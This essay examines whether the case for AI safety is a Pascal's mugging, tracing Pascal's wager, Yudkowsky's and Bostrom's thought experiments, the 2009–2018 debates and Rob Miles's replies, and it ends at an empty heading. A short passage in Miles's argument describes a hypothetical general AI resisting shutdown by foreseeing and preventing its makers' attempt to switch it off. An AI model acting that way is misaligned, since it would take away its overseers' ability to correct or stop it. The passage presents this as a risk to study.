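# Rob Miles's "Is AI Safety a Pascal's Mugging?" and the tiny-probability objection to AI safety

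## Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In 2019 Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience on YouTube, released a video called "Is AI Safety a Pascal's Mugging?". It answers the common objection that people who worry about an AI catastrophe have let enormous stakes outweigh a negligible probability. The objection is named after a thought experiment in which a man reasons this way and gives his wallet to a stranger. To judge the objection, one has to know what, if anything, is wrong with the man's reasoning.

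### Expected value and the wager

The thought experiment is a puzzle about expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a friend offers a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Playing gains two dollars half the time and loses one dollar the other half, so its expected value is (2 × 1/2) − (1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so the game is worth playing. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, which also gives the general rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

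Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this reasoning to religion in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that a person who cannot know whether God exists should still live as a believer, because that is the better bet.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite reward | Some finite value |
| Wager against God | Some finite value | Some finite value |

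(Some readers of Pascal put an infinite loss in the lower left cell, which strengthens the conclusion.) Let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God is worth p times infinity plus a finite amount, which is infinite for every p above zero. Wagering against God is worth a finite amount whatever p is. So a reader who puts the probability of God's existence at one in a trillion should wager the same way as one who puts it at one half, and only a reader who puts it at zero can avoid this conclusion.

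Critics have mostly replied that the table leaves out other possible gods. If reason cannot settle whether Pascal's God exists, it presumably cannot rule out other gods either, and the same arithmetic supports wagering on each of them. Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. The philosopher Cargile showed how easily one can invent more candidates: for any number x, imagine a god who prefers contemplating x to every other activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits Martin with the "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Defenders of the wager answer that some gods are more probable than others, and that probability can break a tie between infinite rewards. They may be right, but the wager was attractive because the size of the probability made no difference.

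Infinite payoffs cause trouble even with a single god. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this policy is worth as much as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins, or of ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger, since there is some small chance that the person will end up a believer anyway. The philosophers Duff and Hájek concluded that the argument is invalid because, even if one grants Pascal every premise, his rule does not favour wagering for God over anything else.

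### The mugging: the same bet with finite stakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, showed in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that a problem like the wager's can arise without infinity. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow than that but is still finite, and a tiny probability of so many deaths still seems to outweigh five dollars.

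Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a three-page dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, finds that he has forgotten his gun, and tries persuasion instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will bring him double its contents tomorrow, or even ten times as much. Pascal declines, and the mugger asks how likely it is that the promise would be kept. Pascal guesses one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. The expected value of that offer is twice what Pascal would hand over.

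Pascal, whose wallet holds ten livres, reasonably replies that he believes the man less as the promised sum grows. He put the chance of receiving 100 livres at one in a thousand, and he thinks 20,000 is much less likely because he doubts the man has that much money.

So the mugger stops offering money. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of happy life. Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he sets no upper limit on the value of more days. He puts the chance that the man has such powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal wonders aloud whether infinite values have confused him, as they may have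 in the wager. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal gives him the wallet.

The puzzle arises only if the promised reward grows faster than its probability shrinks. If R is the promised reward and p(R) is the probability that it arrives, the offer is worth p(R) × R. When a reward ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the product stays the same and the mugger gains nothing by raising his bid. When it is half as likely, every tenfold raise makes the offer five times as valuable, and enough raises will make it worth more than any wallet, however small the initial probability. Bostrom's Pascal commits himself to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion before he hears how many days are on offer, and he doesn't change it afterwards.

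Yudkowsky had a reason for thinking that the probability shrinks too slowly. On the usual formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's starting probability halves for every extra binary digit, or bit, in the shortest computer program that describes it. Twenty extra bits divide the probability by about a million. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, and adding another arrow takes only a few more bits but increases the number of victims beyond anything one can picture.

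Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* that Bostrom's numbers are too small by this standard. One thousand quadrillion is 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. Even a promise of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives might not trouble him, since a full description of the stranger's higher universe could well take more than 332 bits, which is enough to lower the probability to one in a googol. A promise of a googolplex lives (10 raised to the power of a googol) would trouble him, because nobody can maintain that the stranger's story takes a googol bits to write down. So on Yudkowsky's account the paradox begins only with numbers far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. People who call any long shot with high stakes a Pascal's mugging have usually dropped that condition.

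Yudkowsky first posed the puzzle to ask how an ideal reasoner, including an AI that calculates its expected utilities exactly, should decide, since a human would dismiss the stranger.

The many-gods objection is harder to apply to the mugging than to the wager. Rival infinities could cancel, since they all count as the same size, but the mugger's stakes are finite. Perhaps he will kill all those people only if he does get the money, but that possibility cancels his threat only if the two are exactly equally probable. Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should be, since the stranger made one claim and not the other. Any remaining difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, is enough to decide whether to pay. The problem also arises without a mugger. An agent that adds up utility over every hypothesis it can describe will keep meeting wilder hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their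 probabilities shrink. The sum never converges, so the agent has no expected utilities to compare.

### Reasons to refuse, and what they cost

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. Very few people defend paying, and anyone who did pay could be exploited again by the next stranger who named a bigger number. The difficulty is finding a reason to refuse that doesn't lead to bad conclusions in other cases.

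One could put a ceiling on utility. If Bostrom's Pascal held that nothing could be worth more to him than a trillion happy days, a chance of one in 10 quadrillion would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day, and he could keep his wallet no matter what the mugger promised. But an agent that has already secured enough good to be near its ceiling sees almost no point in saving another billion lives, and it barely distinguishes a vast catastrophe from one a thousand times worse. There is also no obvious reason to set the ceiling at a trillion days rather than a thousand trillion, and a higher ceiling makes it easier for a slightly more plausible mugger to succeed.

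The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. If N people exist, only a handful of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so the chance that any given person is in that position is roughly one in N. A stranger who claims a thousand times as many victims should therefore become a thousand times less believable. The probability shrinks at just the rate needed to stop the mugging, and the argument for shrinking it doesn't depend on the need to stop the mugging.

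*Pascal's Muggle* is largely about the problems this penalty causes. Suppose the stranger responds to doubt by tearing a hole in the sky. Someone who gave his claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex would need on the order of a googol bits of evidence to change her mind, which is more than a human life contains. She would have to go on believing that he cannot save a googolplex people, even while looking at the hole. She would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that humanity could one day have a googolplex descendants. The penalty causes no such trouble with less extreme numbers. Yudkowsky put the prior chance of being one of the humans on whom a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depends at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome, and a look around the room supplies more than that. He kept the penalty, together with the one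 for complexity, as the best candidate he knew, and called the problem wide open. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on tactics against the mugging noted that the penalty also doesn't address a threat to make one person suffer with unimaginable intensity, because it depends on the number of people affected.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took a different approach in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He first argued that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars should not outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence. The site BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, then 3.66, to every beer. Three five-star reviews gave a beer a score of about 3.97, and a hundred gave it about 4.88.

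Karnofsky treated the mugger's claim as an unreliable estimate, like the rating of a beer with hardly any reviews. Suppose someone knows from experience that the values of her actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She is then told that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule averages the prior mean of 0 and the estimate of X, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which gives X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X for large X. A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so once X is above 1, the more the mugger promises, the less she should expect to gain.

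The weak spot in Karnofsky's argument is the prior, or starting assumption. He admitted that priors are hard to justify, since a deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with everything people do for others. When BeerAdvocate changed its prior, its rankings changed dramatically. Karnofsky's result also depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes values far from the average extremely improbable. If enormous effects are rare but less rare than a bell curve implies, the adjusted value can keep rising as the claimed value rises. Yudkowsky's complexity-based prior treats enormous effects as less improbable in this way, so an opponent can fairly say that Karnofsky avoided the mugging by assuming a prior that rules it out.

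Hanson's and Karnofsky's proposals both require great confidence, in advance, that huge claims are false. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such confidence as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. The post concedes that this does not remove every reckless gamble, and that evidence of large effects may still turn up.

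The simplest remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million. Most people probably do something like this without thinking about it. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, but a worse problem is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A disaster with a 1-in-100 chance of happening this century is far above the threshold. But a century has about 52 million minutes, so the same disaster has only about a 1-in-5.2-billion chance of happening in any given minute, which is far below it. Someone who asked every minute whether to take precautions would always answer no, and so would run the whole 1-in-100 risk.

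*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests fixing this by adding up the risk first and then choosing a policy for the whole of it. Roughly one person in 100 eventually dies in a car crash, which is well above any sensible threshold. Wearing a seatbelt on one 500-mile drive therefore makes sense as part of a general habit, even if the risk on that drive alone would fall below the threshold. This works well enough for the minutes and the century. But someone still has to decide which risks to add together, and whether to add them up over one drive, one driver's lifetime or every driver on the road. The same threshold can give a different answer for each choice.

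## How the objection was turned on AI safety, 2009 to 2018

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue about Pascal and the mugger, also wrote the paper that did most to make AI safety look like a mugging. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he tried to put a value on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. Nearly all of that value comes from people who do not exist yet. On his most cautious estimate, 10¹⁶ of them could live if humanity survives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would therefore be worth an expected hundred million lives.

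His larger estimate assumed that people will travel between solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers, which would allow 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He still found that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out an error in his arithmetic. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, so the product is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's figure was 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, but people tend to distrust an argument when such a large error makes no difference to its conclusion.

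Bostrom concluded from these figures that one might argue even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. A donor who accepts this hardly needs to ask whether a project is likely to work, just as the Pascal in Bostrom's story hardly needed to ask whether the mugger was honest.

Bostrom had made a similar case ten years earlier without relying on tiny probabilities. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the colonisation of space by more than ten million years. Whether anyone can reduce the risk by that much is a hard but ordinary question about what people can achieve. The 2013 figures seemed to make answering that question unnecessary, and critics mostly objected to those figures.

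### Yudkowsky disowns the argument

The charge is older than Bostrom's 2013 paper. In March 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about it in a post called *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He had remarked over lunch that if physics lets a civilisation last for ever, losing that future would outweigh every finite mistake. His companion asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky kept hearing the same objection to cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them) whenever someone mentioned that it might add a thousand years of life.

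Yudkowsky thought people who respond this way reason badly. They notice that the payoff is so large that the argument would hold even if the probability were tiny. Then they conclude that the probability *is* tiny, and stop thinking about it. But a large payoff isn't improbable just because it is large. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is very improbable and because rival gods cancel the bet. Anyone who makes the same complaint about cryonics has to show that it has the same defects.

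One LessWrong user replied that Yudkowsky had been unfair to these people, and that if they had made a mistake, it was in misjudging what the speaker was arguing. That seems right in at least some cases, because a listener who is told about a thousand years of life but given no probability may well assume that the argument depends entirely on the size of the benefit.

A commenter under a later post of Yudkowsky's supplied the probability for cryonics by multiplying four estimates: 95 per cent that preserving the brain preserves the mind, 80 per cent that freezing keeps the necessary information, 30 per cent that a future society can recover it, and 20 per cent that the company keeps him frozen and somebody revives him. The product is just under 5 per cent, and he signed up. Another commenter pointed out that a person also has to die in a way that leaves the brain fit to freeze, so 5 per cent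 was too high. The estimate was still far higher than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion, and the two commenters could argue about it.

Yudkowsky had a similar argument about AI on LessWrong in 2013. A critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky founded, pointed to a recorded talk and said it relied on multiplying odds of about 1 in 2,000 by seven billion lives. Before watching the talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown it if the probability it gave of saving the world was no higher than that. He said he did not take on long-term projects at such low odds, though he did sometimes avoid dangers that were just as unlikely.

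The talk turned out to contain a different calculation. The speaker put the chance that AI eventually arrives at 80 per cent, that it kills everyone if nobody builds in safeguards at 80 per cent, that people succeed in building them at 40 per cent, and that current work is the reason they succeed at 30 per cent. These multiply to nearly 8 per cent. Yudkowsky disputed some of these numbers but said that sane people start internet companies on a 7 per cent chance of a large payoff. The critic dropped the 1 in 2,000 figure and disputed the 30 per cent instead. He said that for a donor, it has to be the probability that humanity survives with this organisation and dies without it, and that no donor could be so confident of having picked the right one.

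This objection was better than his first one. Yudkowsky replied to it most fully in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, where he distinguished a whole effort from a single dollar given to it. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar gets a tiny share of the credit, and he didn't consider that Pascalian. He thought the reasoning would be Pascal's only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and people used the payoff to end the discussion.

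Most of that post concerns the opposite danger, of assigning something a small probability in order to dismiss it. Yudkowsky retells a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky thought that Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as ten per cent, and suspected that he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had seen Rabi's answer coming. He did not conclude that Fermi should have multiplied a small probability by large stakes. A person who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can avoid acting on anything if he is also free to make the probabilities up. One easy way to get a tiny probability is to list everything that must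 go right and leave out the alternative routes to the same result.

Yudkowsky rejected arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but he continued to hold that the value of future galaxies puts existential risk ahead of every other cause. He advised looking for a project with a fair chance of reducing that risk, and because he was confident that some existed, he saw no need to bother with long shots. But he added in the post about Fermi that nobody could justify giving up even a tiny reduction in existential risk for work that does nothing to secure humanity's long-term future. That seems to put a long shot ahead of ordinary charity if nothing better is available. In *Pascal's Muggle* he complained that people now used "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes charitable appeal, whatever its probability, and he regretted having invented the term.

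### Matthews at Google

The objection reached a much larger audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews published *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* in Vox. He had attended a conference for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, on Google's campus in Mountain View. Matthews admired much of the movement's work on global poverty and factory farming, but worried that its money and attention were moving towards computer science research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

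Matthews gave the arithmetic behind the remark in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) highlighted. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. He then gave Bostrom's figure of 10⁵².

When Matthews raised doubts about whether anyone could do much about AI, people commonly replied that even a very small chance of reducing the risk would beat anything one could do about poverty. His article compares this to giving $10 to a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless he can cast a spell. The odds that he is telling the truth may be minuscule, but with 10⁵² lives at stake the $10 still looks like a bargain.

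Matthews also complained that the probabilities were made up. He did not believe anyone could tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI cuts the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by a number with some fifty more zeros, which would save a minute fraction of one life.

Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that anyone could tell. He counted the zeros in Matthews's smaller number, made it 10⁻⁶⁶, and tried to imagine an event that unlikely. In his example, a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, all within about a second. A newspaper then lands on his body, reporting a tied presidential election between Trump and Sanders and winning lottery numbers that match his ticket for the second week running. Alexander put the probability of the whole sequence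 at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure. He added that Matthews would have the same trouble with asteroids, because Bostrom's argument applies to them just as it does to AI. Yet scientists can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, and it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶.

Alexander was right about 10⁻⁶⁶, but his reply does not remove the difficulty. With 10⁵² lives at stake, $1,000 saves at least one life in expectation if it has at least a 10⁻⁵² chance of preventing extinction. A critic who cannot tell 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore has to donate either way, and this feature of the argument had reminded Matthews of the wizard. Alexander said that the people worried about AI did not depend on such reasoning and seldom used it, but his own reply defended it.

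Ryan Carey responded differently in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He declined to defend the argument Matthews had heard, noting that MIRI had rejected it years before. But that argument counted against AI safety work in general only if the work's chance of success really was tiny, and Carey said Matthews had given no reason to think it was even below one in a hundred. Matthews had raised four doubts in a single paragraph: AI might be impossible, intelligence might not be enough to give a machine power over people, AI systems might behave as tools without aims of their own, and nobody had explained what a "friendly" AI would be. Carey replied that uncertainty about these questions is a reason to put the odds nearer to 50 per cent than to 10⁻¹⁵.

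That works for some of the doubts. Someone with no idea whether human-level AI is possible has no grounds for calling it a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, and four separate doubts at even odds still leave a 1 in 16 chance. It works less well for whether a given piece of research will help, since most early attempts to solve a hard problem with few people presumably fail. When a commenter asked Carey for evidence on this point, he admitted that it was the harder part. He could list some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments, but he said that none of these yet showed how to build a safe AI.

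Another commenter, who had been at the same conference, thought Carey had missed Matthews's point. He argued that the evidence in 2015 fitted a success rate of 10⁻¹⁵ about as well as any other tiny number, and that a donation was a good investment only if the true rate was above some minimum that nobody could establish. He had also heard people at the conference argue from the stakes alone, as Matthews had reported. Carey said that people should probably stop arguing that way.

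### Wiblin puts numbers on it

Carey had borrowed a comparison from Robert Wiblin, who spoke at the conference. Wiblin estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of swinging the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone reject campaigning simply because it offers a small chance of a large benefit, though people may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort.

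Later in 2015, Wiblin argued for AI safety in the same way, using a set of beliefs that someone in the field might hold.

| Step | Figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years | 10% | 10% |
| Harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem | 30% | 3% |
| Proportion of that chance added by five suitable people working on it for their whole careers | 1% | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |
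| One person's share | One fifth | 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000 |

He checked the third figure against the size of the field. Five more people would have increased total effort by about 20 per cent, so crediting them with 1 per cent of the possible success did not seem excessive.

If failure meant the death of the roughly seven billion people then alive, a 1 in 17,000 chance of preventing it would be worth about 400,000 lives, without counting any future generations. That is a great deal for one career. The odds are also at least six times better than the campaign volunteer's. Wiblin compared them to the odds that an extra scientist would bring forward a cure for malaria, or that an extra worker would help keep an Ebola outbreak from becoming a pandemic, and few people would call either of those efforts a Pascal's mugging.

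Wiblin said it was completely reasonable to think his numbers were far too optimistic, to wonder whether early work might do harm, or to prefer waiting until people understood the problem better. He also acknowledged that the problem might prove unnecessary to solve, fairly easy, or nearly hopeless. He wanted critics to argue for one of these views with evidence and to stop using "Pascal's mugging" as a quick dismissal.

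The 1 in 3,300 chance for Wiblin's five-person team is lower than the 1 in 2,000 at which Yudkowsky said he would not take on a project. Only the 3 per cent in the second row is clearly higher, and that figure is for the safety effort as a whole. Wiblin's example leaves open whether to judge a career by the 3 per cent or by the 1 in 17,000. The comparison with elections also matches the size of the probabilities better than the evidence behind them. Pollsters can use many past elections to estimate how often one is close, but there were no past superintelligences against which to check the 10 per cent or the 30 per cent.

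### The people who did argue from stakes alone

The first commenter to answer Wiblin thought Wiblin was attacking a position that few people held. The commenter said "Pascal's mugging" might be a poor response to AI safety as a whole, but was perhaps the only response to arguments like Bostrom's, which made up most of what the commenter heard in favour of work on existential risk. Another commenter cited *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom, which the New Yorker had just published. In Khatchadourian's summary, extinction would be near-infinitely bad however improbable it was, so even the smallest step towards preventing it was near-infinitely valuable.

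Wiblin said Bostrom had told him that he never put it to the journalist that way. A commenter replied that the journalist had taken it straight from Bostrom's paper, the source of the figure of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had also encountered the argument, and for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters. He found this odd because the term "Pascal's mugging" came from MIRI.

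Wiblin conceded that people, including Bostrom, had made the argument, and he didn't think it obviously wrong. He described it as a fallback for someone convinced that the work will almost certainly fail, and said he would rather persuade that person that it might succeed. One commenter didn't find this an interesting exchange, because any group can offer one argument, hear it answered, and then say that the answer doesn't affect its other arguments. That complaint is fair against a person who switches arguments mid-conversation, but less so against the many who, like Yudkowsky, had never relied on the stakes alone.

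Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives what it calls the standard resolution. Some people would call 1 per cent a very small probability, but the mugging involves probabilities like one divided by 3↑↑↑3. Ordinary expected value reasoning works well enough at 1 per cent, and the chance of reducing the risk from AI is closer to 1 per cent than to the mugger's odds. Only the last claim is about AI, and it is the one a critic would want defended.

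By 2018 it was fairly clear that the objection applies to anyone who says the future is so large that any chance of saving it is enough. If someone claims a substantial chance and gives reasons for it, the objection doesn't apply, and a critic has to answer the reasons. Karnofsky had said much the same in the 2013 LessWrong discussion. He thought the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one, and that a charity working on existential risk deserves support only if it can make a strong case that it will have some effect.

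## What Miles's 2019 video argues

People working on AI safety had been answering the objection for ten years before Robert Miles made his video, but mostly in blog posts and comment threads that few outsiders read. In Byford and Miles's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021), Miles describes himself as a science communicator or populariser and says his channel is aimed at the general public. In Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a 2025 interview, he recalls helping with videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, while working on a PhD in AI. He noticed that other people kept explaining technical ideas badly for no obvious reason, and concluded that he might be good at explaining them. He gave up the PhD and started his own channel.

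Miles chose YouTube because he thinks videos influence opinion more than people admit. He told Greenberg (2021), in *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, that people often pick up an argument from a video and then credit a book they haven't read.

### The question and the answer

The description of *Is AI Safety a Pascal's Mugging?* starts from the principle, which hardly anyone disputes, that a very unlikely event is still worth thinking about if its consequences are big enough. Miles then asks, "What's the limit though?" The principle needs one, because it leads people to insure their houses but also led Pascal, in Bostrom's story, to give away his wallet.

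Miles's answer to the question in his title is no, because the case for AI safety does not rest on a negligible probability. Yudkowsky and Wiblin had already replied in much the same way. The reply doesn't require anyone to find the limit, since a risk that is far above every limit a sensible person might choose will be above the right one too. As a set of premises, it looks like this:

1. An argument is a Pascal's mugging only if it needs enormous stakes to make up for a negligible probability.
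2. The case for AI safety claims that the probability of catastrophe is substantial, and the reasons it gives concern how people build AI systems and how those systems could fail.
3. So the case for AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first is close to a definition and fits the thought experiment. The second is true of Wiblin but false of the conference-goers Dylan Matthews met, so the conclusion applies to only some of the people who make the case for AI safety.

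An argument can also be a Pascal's mugging when the person making it claims a substantial probability, because the estimate that matters is the listener's. A mugger could claim a 30 per cent chance that he comes from the Seventh Dimension, but it would still be a mugging if Pascal put the chance at one in 10 quadrillion and paid because of the size of the reward. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10⁻²⁰. Replying "even so, think of the stakes" would repeat the mugger's argument, whereas giving reasons to think 10⁻²⁰ is far too low would be an ordinary argument about the facts.

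### Holding the stakes fixed

One way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, though not Miles's own, is to count only the roughly eight billion people now alive and vary only the probability that AI kills everyone.

| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | less than one ten-billionth of a death |

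At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, more than the population of most countries. At 10⁻²⁰, it is practically zero. Getting back to 80 million would require 8 × 10²⁷ lives at stake, which is possible only by counting future people, as Bostrom did. The mugger also gets his way by raising the stakes. An argument that works without raising the stakes is a different kind of argument, even though it also multiplies a probability by a large number.

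The table doesn't show which probability to choose, since the multiplication would be just as correct if someone assigned a 1 per cent chance to an alien invasion. It also doesn't show where a sensible precaution becomes a mugging. One forum post, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, treats one-in-a-million risks as ordinary because people routinely insure against or try to prevent them. At one in 100 million, the expected loss is 80 deaths, which might justify some effort but hardly a new field of research. Miles's question about the limit is therefore still a good one for anyone whose estimate falls in the lower half of the table.

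The figures also cover the whole danger, and no single action would remove all of it. Thornley later based an objection on this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. One reader replied that a high risk does defeat the Pascal's mugging objection in its usual form, because people who raise it usually ask what society should do and assume that society could do something.

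### Why Miles thinks the probability is substantial

The second premise is only as good as the reasons behind it. Miles went through his in two interviews in 2021.

Miles told Byford that many AI systems are best understood as agents, meaning systems that have a goal and choose actions to further it. A chess program's goal is checkmate and its actions are moves. Checkmate is easy to define, but most of what people want is not. A goal that someone can write down precisely tends to differ from the one they had in mind. Miles gave the example of a system that pursued human happiness as hard as possible, which might put everyone on a heroin drip because people could well feel happiest that way.

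The mistake hardly matters in a weak system, since its makers can switch it off and try again. It also hardly matters in a system that is very strong but narrow. Miles gave Greenberg the example of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo acts only on the board, so anyone who comes into conflict with it can lose only a game of Go. A general system acts in the same world as its makers, and that world includes its off switch. It can foresee their attempt to switch it off, much as it would an opponent's move in a game, and prevent it if being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal. If the system is also more capable than its makers, they should expect to lose that conflict.

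Miles thought the problem might be solvable by having systems learn what people care about from data, though the known methods made strong assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

A critic can dispute every step of this argument. Perhaps designers will avoid building systems that pursue a goal single-mindedly, or the systems will learn human preferences well enough that the remaining errors are harmless. These are disagreements about engineering, and experiments could help settle them, unlike the mugger's claims about the Seventh Dimension, which nobody can test. So the second premise seems right about the kind of reasons available, although those reasons don't by themselves give a probability.

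Miles also gave Greenberg a less convincing argument: even setting aside the reasons to expect a bad outcome, AI will have an enormous effect on the future, and nobody has a strong technical explanation of why current methods should produce systems that behave safely. This is a fair criticism of the field, but nobody has a technical proof that the stranger in the alley lacks magic powers, and people still don't give him a 10 per cent chance of having them. A missing safety argument is alarming only where there is already some reason to expect danger, so this argument depends on the first one.

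He also answered people who dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. He told Byford that most science-fiction predictions fail, but that every important prediction about technology that came true sounded like science fiction beforehand. He therefore thought the label didn't make a claim any less likely. That goes a little too far, because if most such predictions fail, a new one probably will too. But even if 99 in every 100 failed, that record alone would still leave a 1 per cent chance (the second row of the table), which is far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

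### From 10 to 90 per cent

In 2025, Shapira asked Miles for his P(doom), the probability he assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Miles said he didn't know. He thought anyone below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent was overconfident, and that a person could plausibly defend any number in between.

Most of that spread comes from his uncertainty about what people will do. He was fairly confident that humanity would be fine if it made all the right choices, and equally confident that it would not be fine if it ignored the problem, but he had no idea which it would do. He said his views on the technical side were fairly stable, but his views on politics swung with his blood sugar, how much he had slept and how long he had spent on X. The estimate also affects the risk itself, because if everyone believed the risk was 99 per cent, they would act on that belief and change it.

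So the range is a poor guide to what will happen, but answering the objection requires only that the risk not be negligible. Miles thought that anything above a fraction of one per cent was unacceptably high, or enough to make AI humanity's most important problem. If even the bottom of his range is twenty times too high, the risk is 0.5 per cent, and the expected loss among people now alive is 40 million.

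Miles disliked arguing about the number. He asked Shapira to imagine a skyscraper whose engineers disagree about whether it will collapse and kill everyone inside. Some say the chance is 80 per cent, while others call them doomers and say it is two or three per cent. Nobody should put up the building on either figure. Shapira suggested that if everyone agreed on one in 10,000, most people could leave the problem to a few specialists. Miles didn't offer a cut-off, and said he did not know what standard bridge-builders use. He wanted the builders to provide a carefully checked argument that the structure will not fail, so that the only remaining risk is a mistake in the argument.

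The skyscraper comparison works well against the builders, since a 1 in 200 chance of collapse is reason enough to stop work. But it is not obviously a reason for a passer-by to retrain as a structural engineer or give the engineers money, and those choices are closer to the ones Matthews and Wiblin were arguing about. Miles could reply that everyone is inside this building, which is true, but the passer-by still wouldn't know what she could do about the risk.

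### The critic's reason

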